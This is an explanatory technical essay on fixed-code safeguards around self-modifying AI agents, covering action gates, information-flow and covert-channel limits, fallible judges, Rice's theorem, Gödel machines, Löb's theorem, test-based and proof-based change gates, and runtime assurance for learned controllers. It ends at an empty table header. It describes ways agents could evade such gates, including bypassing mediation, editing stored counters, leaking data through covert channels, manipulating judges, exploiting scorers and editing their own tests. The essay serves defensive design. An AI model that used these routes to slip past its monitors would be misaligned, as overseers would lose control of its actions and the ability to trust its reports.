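Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. Π is the list of facts available to the gate, and T is the set of tests that its rules may use, such as "equal to" or "at most 500". RA[T; Π] contains the sets of traces that a register automaton can recognise with those tests and facts. A register automaton is a state machine with extra memory for data and counters, for example one counter for each recipient. The gate can enforce a rule if each violation shows up at a definite step and the gate has enough memory and facts to recognise that step. For a gate written in unrestricted code, the second condition is that a program can decide from the available facts whether a finite trace is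 still good.

One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks an action exactly when the action would take the automaton into a bad state. The actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. A compliant stream never leads to a bad state, so the gate is also transparent.

The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If P is not a safety property, some violating trace x has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x could still be the beginning of a compliant trace. The gate must allow the first action of x, because a transparent gate may not disturb a compliant trace that starts the same way. The same reasoning applies to every later action, so the gate allows all of x. Since x violates P, the gate is not sound. In the payment example, x is a payment followed by an endless series of other actions,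 none of which is a confirmation. Ray also shows that the argument still holds for gates that can make random decisions or substitute actions.

We still have to show that the automaton can recognise Good(P). A sound and transparent gate passes a finite stream unchanged exactly when the stream is a good prefix, so the gate's own states and tests provide the automaton that the theorem requires.

### Why the proof survives a change in the agent

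The soundness theorem holds for every stream of proposals, including streams in which the next proposal depends on which earlier ones the gate blocked. The proof does not depend on the agent's weights, instructions or aims. If an agent rewrites its prompt halfway through a run, the theorem still holds because the proposals before and after the change form one stream.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that do security work. The proof also covers any sequence of proposed actions and makes no assumptions about how the language model behaves, but it does assume that the monitor intercepts the relevant events and extracts them correctly from the agent's calls.

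Like Zhang and Zhang's proof about ceilings on authority, these results still apply without a new proof each time the agent modifies itself, as long as the change leaves their assumptions intact.

### A daily cap, step by step

A rule might cap transfers at 500 per recipient per day. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient each day, starting at 0. When the agent proposes a transfer of v, the gate checks whether the counter plus v is at most 500. If it is, the gate allows the transfer and adds v to the counter. Suppose the agent proposes four transfers to the same recipient on one day.

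| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Test | Verdict | Counter after |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| 300 | 0 | 0 + 300 = 300, within the cap | Allow | 300 |
| 250 | 300 | 300 + 250 = 550, above the cap | Block | 300 |
| 200 | 300 | 300 + 200 = 500, within the cap | Allow | 500 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 + 1 = 501, above the cap | Block | 500 |

The rule limits only money that has moved, so the blocked transfer of 250 adds nothing to the counter. A gate that counted attempted transfers would have wrongly blocked the transfer of 200 too. The order of proposals affects which transfers go through, but no order can take the total above 500.

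If the agent rewrites its own instructions after the second step and becomes determined to empty the account, the third and fourth verdicts stay the same. The recipient can still receive at most 500 that day, although the agent may now have a bad reason for sending it. The counter must keep its value when the agent restarts after changing itself. If it reset to 0, each new version could send another 500.

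The cap also limits only the amount each recipient gets, so ten recipients could receive 500 each, a total of 5,000, without a violation. To limit the total, a designer has to add an overall quota, which the same kind of automaton can enforce with one more counter.

### What has to be true outside the proof

The theorem's guarantee applies to a real system only where that system matches the theorem's model. The first requirement is complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate, because a transfer that bypasses it is not counted. Schneider noted that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule against sending must cover them all. Ray's model also fixes the types of action in advance, but a self-modifying agent may add new types with its tools. One safe response is to block any action that the rules do not cover. Ray's restricted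 policy language, described below, does this by default by treating any case the rules leave out as a violation.

The gate must also be tamper-proof. For the daily cap, this applies to the counters as well as the code, because an agent that can edit the file storing the totals can get around the cap even if the gate's code is read-only.

Finally, the gate can enforce the cap only if it has the correct amount, recipient and day for each transfer. Ray therefore has a trusted clock attach the day. If the agent supplied it, the gate could end up applying the rule to a false date. Similarly, a person with two accounts has two counters unless a reliable source links the accounts.

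The model also leaves out the side effects of a refusal, such as delays, retries and what the agent learns from being blocked. These affect how much useful work gets done, but they don't affect soundness, because soundness covers every later proposal. In Ray's closed-loop experiment, blocking changed what the agent did next.

### Rules that compare one run with another

Suppose an assistant reads a confidential file about a merger and then books its user a hotel in Lisbon. The trace doesn't show whether the file influenced the booking, because that depends on which hotel the assistant would have booked if the file had said something else. Checking a rule that secret information must not influence visible behaviour therefore requires comparing several possible runs. Computer scientists call the strict form of this rule noninterference.

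A monitor that follows a single run cannot exactly enforce a rule that depends on other runs, such as one restricting information flow. Schneider explained that whether information flows from one variable to another depends partly on the values the second variable takes in other runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this point to language-model agents. A single run always satisfies a rule that demands equal behaviour across runs, because there is nothing to compare it with. The paper concludes that no monitor of single runs can enforce such a rule completely without also rejecting runs that comply.

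A gate can enforce a stricter safety property instead. It might block every outgoing message once the agent has read the confidential file, which prevents the leak through messages but also stops harmless ones. A less drastic method, taint tracking, labels secret data and follows the label through the program. The gate then blocks any output that contains labelled data. According to *Local Allow, Global Deny*, this covers direct flows of data but also blocks some harmless output. It does not cover cases where the file only influences the agent's choices, as in the hotel booking, where no word of the file appears in the output.

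Developers of current gates acknowledge this limit. *PACE* (2026), a system that controls agents' tool calls based on where their data came from, uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it.

### Information that leaves by other routes

A gate can apply rules only to what its trace records, and a program may reveal information through effects that no rule lists. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run a borrowed program on private data without letting it pass the data to its owner. He found three kinds of route:

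- Storage that the system maintains, such as a temporary file that the owner can read.
- Legitimate channels that the program needs for its work. The owner must receive a bill, for example, and the amount can encode information.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. A program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can measure the resulting slowdown.

Lampson thought that designers could block any route they had identified, though doing so would sometimes be very demanding. Finding them all is harder, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to do so for any system of even moderate complexity. He suggested a less demanding alternative, which is to limit how much information a channel can carry. For example, restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits. That may be acceptable when the secret is a long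 document, but it is enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

He also assumes that a confined program keeps no memory between calls, since it could otherwise collect data in one call and hand it over in another. Agents with persistent memory break this assumption by design. A fixed layer can partly restore it by keeping separate memories for separate users or tasks, but the agent then learns less than it might have.

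### Facts that only a fallible judge can supply

The rule against emailing private data fails for a different reason. In practice, the gate relies on a classifier or a language model to tell it whether a text contains private data, and these make mistakes. The rule is a safety property whose bad prefixes end with the offending email, so Theorem 1 would apply if the gate always received the correct answer.

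Let b be the miss rate, the probability that the judge passes an action that violates the rule. If an agent makes H violating attempts and the judge's misses are independent, the probability that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − (1 − b)^H.

If a judge misses 1 per cent of violations, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To keep that probability below 5 per cent, the judge could miss no more than about one violation in 2,000. A counter in ordinary code doesn't have this problem, because its hundredth check is as reliable as its first.

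The 63 per cent figure assumes that every proposal is a violation. If each proposal has only a probability q of being one, Ray's formula becomes 1 − (1 − qb)^H, which gives about 9.5 per cent when q is 10 per cent and the other values are unchanged. Both formulas require that steps are independent and that the gate's decisions do not affect later proposals. Steps are not independent if a judge makes the same mistake on similar texts, and the gate's decisions do affect later proposals if the agent learns from refusals.

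Making the judge stricter lowers the miss rate but increases false blocks. Ray shows that each miss rate has a minimum rate of false blocks, which no combination of judges or extra software can beat using the same information. More information may help, and so may rewording the rule, if the new wording replaces the uncertain question with one that code can answer. For example, a gate that allowed email only to approved recipients would never need to recognise private data, though it would also block many harmless messages.

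Ray measured this trade-off with 23 judges on short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, using 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attack goals. He set each judge's threshold from examples of violations so that the expected miss rate would stay below a target. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything, because only half of the attack goals were available for setting the threshold, too few to justify a less strict one. At a target of 10 per cent, the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate tasks. These rates may not carry over to a working agent, because the judges rated bare instructions rather than complete tool calls, but they show that guaranteeing a low miss rate from few examples of violations can require blocking most legitimate tasks.

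The statistical guarantee is also more fragile than Theorem 1. It holds only if the violations used for calibration resemble those the agent later proposes, and a self-change can end that resemblance without changing the gate. Deliberate manipulation of what the judge reads weakens the guarantee further. If the original guarantee limits the risk of a run of H steps to δ, and manipulation can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, Ray's new limit is δ + Hη, capped at 1. With 100 steps and an η of one percentage point, the limit reaches 1 and so guarantees nothing.

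### Checking whether the rules can ever fire

A gate can also fail because its rules contain a mistake. A rule with contradictory conditions never blocks anything, so its log looks the same as it would if the agent had behaved well. Developers would therefore like a program that checks whether any sequence of actions could violate a given set of rules.

In a rich policy language, no program can decide for every set of rules whether the rules can ever register a violation. Ray proves this for rules with two counters that can go up, go down and respond to reaching zero. Two such counters and a list of instructions are enough to carry out any computation, so someone could write rules that run an arbitrary program one instruction per action and register a violation only if that program finishes. Deciding whether the rules can ever register a violation would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary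 program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem similarly limits what a program can determine about the behavior of other programs.

The rules remain easy to enforce because the gate only has to carry out one instruction at each step and check whether the run has reached a violation. Predicting every possible future of the rules before any run begins is the hard part.

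Ray then describes a restricted language in which the question does have a general answer. Its counters can only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, not another counter, and the counters for different recipients do not affect each other. These restrictions make the number of cases finite. With a cap of 500, the analysis can treat totals of 501 and 5,000 as the same, so each counter needs only the values from 0 to 501. The analysis also needs to consider only one recipient, because if a sequence of transfers breaks the cap for Ana, the transfers to Ana alone break it too.

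The resulting problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with input size. The time may still grow exponentially in the worst case, so a large set of rules could be slow to analyse. Developers can do this analysis before deployment, while the check on each action stays fast.

The restricted language can express many rules that a fixed layer needs, including spending caps, rate limits, authentication before access and a ban on sending after the user withdraws permission. It handles a daily cap by starting a new counter each day instead of resetting one at midnight. It can't express two budgets that refunds can replenish, because they would need counters that go down.

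Such an analysis would be useful where an agent drafts rules for its own gate, as in the self-healing harness described earlier. Before anyone relies on a drafted rule, fixed code could reject it if no sequence of actions can trigger it. A rule that passed could still block the wrong actions, because the analysis shows only that some sequence would trigger it.

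## Whether fixed code can judge a self-change in advance

A change gate, unlike an action gate, has to accept or reject a new version before that version has done any real work, so its decision has to rest on a prediction of what the version will do. That prediction can be based on a mathematical proof about the new version or on tests of it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and only some programs have it. For example, fixed code cannot decide for every program whether it ever outputs a password. Fixed code can still check whether an edit changes more than 12 files by counting them, because the theorem does not cover properties of the edit's text.

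Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply to harm the same kind of proof that Ray uses for policy rules. For any program T and any input, someone can write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could run any program, and conclude that nobody can guarantee its total containment.

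*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

The theorem also allows a judge that refuses whatever it cannot verify. Every program it accepts can be harmless, but it must also refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of those exceptions, and the judge would then decide every case, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues say that any practical judge must have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of those errors can be refusals of harmless programs. If a change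 gate wrongly blocks an improvement, the current version keeps running.

An action gate doesn't need the impossible procedure either. It can let T run within its time limit and block the harmful step if the program attempts it, provided the gate can recognise the harm at that moment.

CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That restriction is hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely write and run new programs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, and this is already close to true of coding agents. A change gate for such an agent has to refuse some harmless changes, accept some risk, or leave part of the work to the action gate and the sandbox.

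### A program that proves its own improvements

The Gödel machine is an extreme version of the cautious option because it requires a proof that every rewrite is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

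The searcher tries candidate rewrites together with candidate proofs, looking for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would yield higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

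Checking the proofs is easy by design. Only six instructions can alter a proof under construction, and none of them can insert an incorrect theorem. Finding proofs is much harder. Some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and others have proofs that need more time or memory than it has. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove for either reason.

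The Gödel machine has no fixed layer of software to contain it, because a rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Its proofs also concern utility, not safety. If the reward function leaves out something people care about, the machine could correctly prove that destroying that thing is an improvement.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A machine that replaces its own proof searcher needs a reason to trust the replacement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, and ran into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle. It comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □p means "the system can prove p", the theorem is

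□(□p → p) → □p.

If a system can prove that p is true whenever the system can prove p, then it can prove p. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates the consequence with a machine that may act only after it has established a statement A, such as "this action is safe". The machine builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine now knows that a proof exists, but it cannot conclude that A is true without the general principle that, by Löb's theorem, it cannot prove. It therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line. If the proof is too long to check, the machine cannot act, even if it has a short proof that the long one exists.

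A successor creates the same problem, except that nobody can check its proofs yet because it hasn't written them. The parent could give the successor weaker rules that the parent can prove sound, but each generation would then reason with weaker rules than the last. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't simply remove the difficulty, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) establishes a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

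Several researchers have found ways around the obstacle, but their solutions have drawbacks. Weaver replaces truth with the weaker notion "assertible" and constructs a system that can prove all its own theorems assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the inconsistency. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a reasoner working with heuristic estimates might be able to trust itself, though nobody yet knows in detail how such a reasoner would work.

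Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that weigh probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents of this kind never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One proof assumes that an agent's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour and that its separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues call the resulting self-trust the product of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Even a better theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its properties, including any bad ones.

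A fixed layer largely avoids the obstacle. The agent may rewrite its methods of finding proofs as often as it likes, because the layer checks each finished proof line by line, so the method that found it need not be trusted. The designers must trust the checker's rules, and the agent cannot improve them. The obstacle would return if the layer had to certify a successor that justified its later actions by its own unchecked proofs. The layer does not need to certify such a successor if an action gate checks those actions.

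### What a test establishes

Working systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on tests instead of proofs. Passing a test shows that one version of an agent met the stated condition on particular tasks in a particular environment, and any broader claim about the agent is an inference.

If the tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work and the agent passes all n of them, its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95 per cent confidence. Infinity Machine's change gate uses five tasks, which gives a bound of 45 per cent. A bound of 1 per cent requires about 300 tasks without a failure. A proof, by contrast, covers every input that its assumptions allow.

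Test tasks are rarely a random sample, and two changes can get the same test results but behave differently later. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a method for detecting such differences before an update becomes permanent. When an agent proposes an update, the method constructs an alternative that gets the same result on the agent's usual check, then runs both from the same starting state and compares the results. In an experiment with ten generations of self-updates, the method reduced the share of runs that suffered degradation from 30.39 to 0.43 per cent, and no degradation remained at the end. Like any test, the comparison can reveal only differences that appear in its runs.

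A test of current behaviour may also miss damage to an agent's ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that unconstrained self-edits can expand the range of patterns an agent can learn until a finite amount of correction no longer generalises to new cases. Such an edit could make later mistakes harder to correct without changing the agent's current test score.

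### Why repeated selection weakens a test

Suppose an agent proposes 20 useless changes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Picking the top scorer also favours lucky results. If 20 versions are equally good and random variation in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score overstates its version's ability by nearly 4 points on average.

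Retesting on a fresh set of tasks would expose versions that scored well by luck. It would be less effective against specification gaming, where a version scores well by exploiting a fault in the scorer, because the fault usually remains when the tasks change. Ganesan reports that two of Infinity Machine's scorers were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them.

The risk grows if the system can edit its own tests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on self-improving robots, reports that one saved verifier was wrong on 91 per cent of the later runs it passed. The review concludes that no editable component should both propose and judge a change. It also notes that undoing a change restores the software but not anything the robot has broken, so limits on trials have to be in place before the system adopts anything.

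Statistical tests can at least limit the risk of accepting a useless change by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate of improvement. It separates the search for changes from the evidence that confirms them, and divides the allowed risk of error across the whole series of changes. In the simplest such scheme, a 5 per cent risk divided equally over 20 tests allows 0.25 per cent for each, so the probability of accepting even one useless change is at most 5 per cent. The stricter tests require more resources and miss more real improvements, and each certificate applies only to the objective that the test measures.

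In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can keep accepting safe changes indefinitely without accepting unsafe ones. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens also requires the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops changing.

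The two requirements conflict if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the gate examines. Under mild conditions,

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. A gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes must therefore also reject more safe ones. If δₙ falls in proportion to 1/n^p for some p above 1, both sums are finite and the gate eventually accepts almost nothing. Some slower schedules can meet both requirements, but a limit still applies to any finite number of changes.

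Scrivens calculates this limit for a gate whose evidence about safe and unsafe changes forms two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The total risk allowance is 1, so the gate would accept one unsafe change on average if every proposal were unsafe. Over 100 proposals, the best possible gate accepts 1 per cent of unsafe changes and about 9 per cent of safe ones. Over a million proposals, it accepts only about 87 changes even if all are safe.

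Scrivens compares this with a verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe and might accept half a million of them. He attributes the gap to a structural difference between classifying changes and verifying them, but the mathematics supports only the narrower conclusion that the limit comes from the overlap in the evidence. His verifier also applies a yes-or-no rule to a single number, the size of the change, and it avoids the limit because no unsafe change is small enough to pass. Any other test that separated safe from unsafe changes as cleanly would avoid it too.

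### The case for demanding proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that building AI to satisfy mathematically proven requirements is the only way to guarantee control of very capable systems. A valid proof holds however intelligent the system is, because even a very intelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may be very hard, so an untrusted AI can search for the proof and a small fixed program can check it.

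This suits self-modifying agents particularly well because a sound checker never passes a change by luck, however many the agent submits. It also works at machine speed, which matters because Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a general design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier certifies, in a form others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

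Suppose an agent proposes to replace the routine it uses to pay invoices. The certificate might show that, for every invoice possible under the world model, the new routine pays no more than the approved amount. Such a proof is realistic for a short program and an exact rule, but far harder for a change to a language model's weights, because nobody has a comparably simple description of what each weight contributes to the model's behaviour.

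### Whether the world model and specification can be right

A certificate for the invoice routine would still hold if a criminal had forged the approval, because the proof takes the approved amount as given. Dickson (2024) argues more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbolic models, not the world, and that many of the dangers people fear most involve systems, such as living organisms, that nobody can model precisely enough. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that formal verification has succeeded with restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and doubt that an AI could work on epidemics or climate change under such restrictions.

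Writing the specification is also difficult. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identified specification as the main bottleneck. On a single benchmark, when language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the original meaning. Inaccurate translations are often still valid as formal language, so a verifier will accept them and may prove the wrong statement. Dantas and colleagues consider the evidence for most of the field's main claims very uncertain.

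Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It can allow for a wide range of possible events, but the certificate must hold for all of them. A monitor can also watch for events outside that range and hand control to a simple backup system. This answers part of the objection, but a wider range makes fewer changes provable, and the monitor can react only to events that its sensors detect.

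They can also point out that every test contains assumptions, usually unstated, about the world and about what counts as success. A formal specification at least lets others inspect those assumptions. That is an advantage, but an agent that searches for provable changes will find gaps in the specification, just as one that searches for high scores finds gaps in a test. Proof removes errors that come from luck and untried cases, but it does not correct a mistaken requirement.

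### Verified changes in 2026

The main public test of the proposal is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme under way at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. ARIA's original plan included a shared language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates. It would also have funded a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities that the method needed.

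ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped the planned second phase of the machine-learning work because the programme's leadership now expected general-purpose AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The leadership therefore thought a dedicated team would add much less than it had seemed at the start. ARIA put more effort into the tools instead and turned towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann, the new programme director, has revised the programme's thesis accordingly.

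ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It is easier to prove things about software than about an epidemic, because software's designers know the rules it runs on. If the projects succeed, they would do more to make fixed layers trustworthy than to certify the changing agents inside them.

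Proofs about agents themselves remain limited. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan for a whole task. Scrivens's verifier comes closer to a proof about a change in the agent. It starts from a version θ₀ already known to be safe, with a safety margin m. If a change of size 1 can reduce the margin by at most L, any change smaller than

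r = m / L

must also be safe. The verifier therefore only has to measure the size of a proposed change.

Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by altering 147,456 parameters added to the model. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the limit were safe by that definition. But the guarantee depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from samples for GPT-2, though he could derive it mathematically for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.

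A cap, rather than the formula, set the limit in this experiment. The reported margin of 16.31 and estimated L of 0.168 give an r of about 97, but Scrivens capped r at 2.53, half the size of the starting parameters. Eight of the 100 changes he sampled outside the cap were unsafe. If any of those eight changes was smaller than 97, the estimate of L was too low and the uncapped guarantee was false.

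Perplexity is a weak indicator of whether a model will leak data or misuse a tool. The sampled changes were also test perturbations, not improvements that an agent had proposed. Even with a better definition of safety, every accepted version would have to stay within distance r of θ₀, so no number of small changes could take the agent further than that. To go further, it would need someone to verify a new starting point.

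## Evidence from learned controllers in vehicles and aircraft

Control engineers have been putting fixed code around untrusted controllers for more than twenty years, often on machines that could kill someone. A small program, the monitor, checks whether the next command from a learned controller, such as a neural network that steers a robot, could put the machine in an unrecoverable state. If so, a simpler controller that the engineers trust takes over. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and they seldom try to verify the learned controller itself. Some learned controllers keep updating their weights while they operate, which makes them self-modifying agents inside a fixed layer.

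### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the classic account of the method in 2001 under the title "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, normally runs the machine.
- A safe controller, simple enough to verify, handles situations that could become dangerous.
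- A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers and update those on running systems. Engineers were therefore using Simplex to manage controller changes before anyone applied it to neural networks.

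Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but cannot verify the fast one. The fast program may rearrange a list but cannot add, delete or alter items, and a verified check then goes through its output once to confirm the order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

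In a vehicle, there may be no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore allows any command from which the safe controller could still recover, even a poor one. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight-control software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

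Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part or the software connecting the two, which is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. The simple part must work despite every fault the design allows for. It must also run on time. Anderson's list doesn't include this condition, but it is essential for a car because the car keeps moving while its computer works.

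### A braking rule worked through

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the condition under which the car may safely accelerate:

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v).

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking deceleration the car can guarantee, A its maximum acceleration, and T the longest possible time between two decisions. In this example, v is 20 m/s (72 km/h), b is 5 m/s², A is 2 m/s² and T is 0.1 s.

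In the worst case, the learned controller applies full acceleration for the whole cycle. The car travels 20 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1²/2 = 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking to a stop from that speed takes 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.80 m. The total is about 42.8 m, which matches the formula's 40 + 1.4 × 2.01. With 50 m available, the monitor can allow the learned controller any acceleration up to A. With only 42 m, the monitor applies the brakes, and the car stops after 40 m with 2 m to spare.

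This calculation does not use the learned controller's weights, training data or aims, because the condition already assumes the most dangerous command the controller could give. If the controller retrained itself between two cycles, or started producing random numbers, the limit would still be 42.8 m. For the same reason, Ray's theorem about action gates still holds if the agent changes.

The researchers verified the rule with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. They proved that a robot starting at rest and following the rule never hits a stationary obstacle, on straight or curved paths, for any permitted values of the symbols.

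The result depends on the car, the road, and the reaction time. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that passed the check at 43 m will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the monitor's arithmetic was correct. If the reaction time T were one second, the limit would rise to 69.4 m, and if T had no maximum, no distance would be safe.

If the obstacle may approach at speeds up to V, the limit grows by V(v/b + (A/b + 1)T). With V = 2 m/s, this adds about 8.3 m and brings the limit to 51.1 m. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because the obstacle may still run into the car, although the car will have stopped before any contact.

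### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so it may discover that an action is dangerous only by trying it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed an algorithm that builds a shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield corrects any action that would break the rule, and it does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm. In all their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is that someone must supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when.

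Newer tools can produce that model automatically in simulated worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that derives the model from a grid-based game and computes the shield once, before training. This works because the game is a program with known rules.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, developed shields that become less strict as measurements arrive. One example is a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track, where the basic rule is the car's braking inequality in another form. In a more realistic version, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious limits on both and tightens them as it measures the train's response, so the train can accelerate in more situations. Experts prove beforehand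 that the method of updating the limits is statistically sound. The code therefore stays fixed while its estimates change, but noisy measurements make the guarantee probabilistic.

Measurement can also reveal that a model is wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes an agent that stops pursuing efficiency when it detects a mismatch between the model and reality, and tries to return to conditions the model covers. Fulton and Platzer warn that verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". The original guarantee no longer applies to a robot outside the conditions the model covers.

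### Retraining behind a fixed monitor

In the original Simplex design, once the safe controller took over, it stayed in control until someone re-enabled the controller it had replaced. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to retrain the learned controller and return control to it automatically.

Their monitor uses a recoverable region R, the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control. If f(s, a) is the state that follows when the machine takes action a in state s, and β(s) is the fallback's action, then

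s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

The monitor switches to the fallback whenever the learned controller, a neural network, proposes an action a for which f(s, a) lies outside R. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, but they do not take effect. The system simulates one step of each action, penalises those that would leave R, and updates the network's weights. The training never changes the monitor or the fallback.

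Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. Adding the required clearance and a small allowance for gaps between sensors brings this to 0.41 m, and the monitor intervenes if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than that. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which stops the two controllers from constantly alternating.

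The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. It was in control for 70,974 time steps, each producing one update to the network. The researchers then tested successive versions of the network without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions, and ended any run at the point where the monitor would have intervened.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After about 71,000 updates |
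|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
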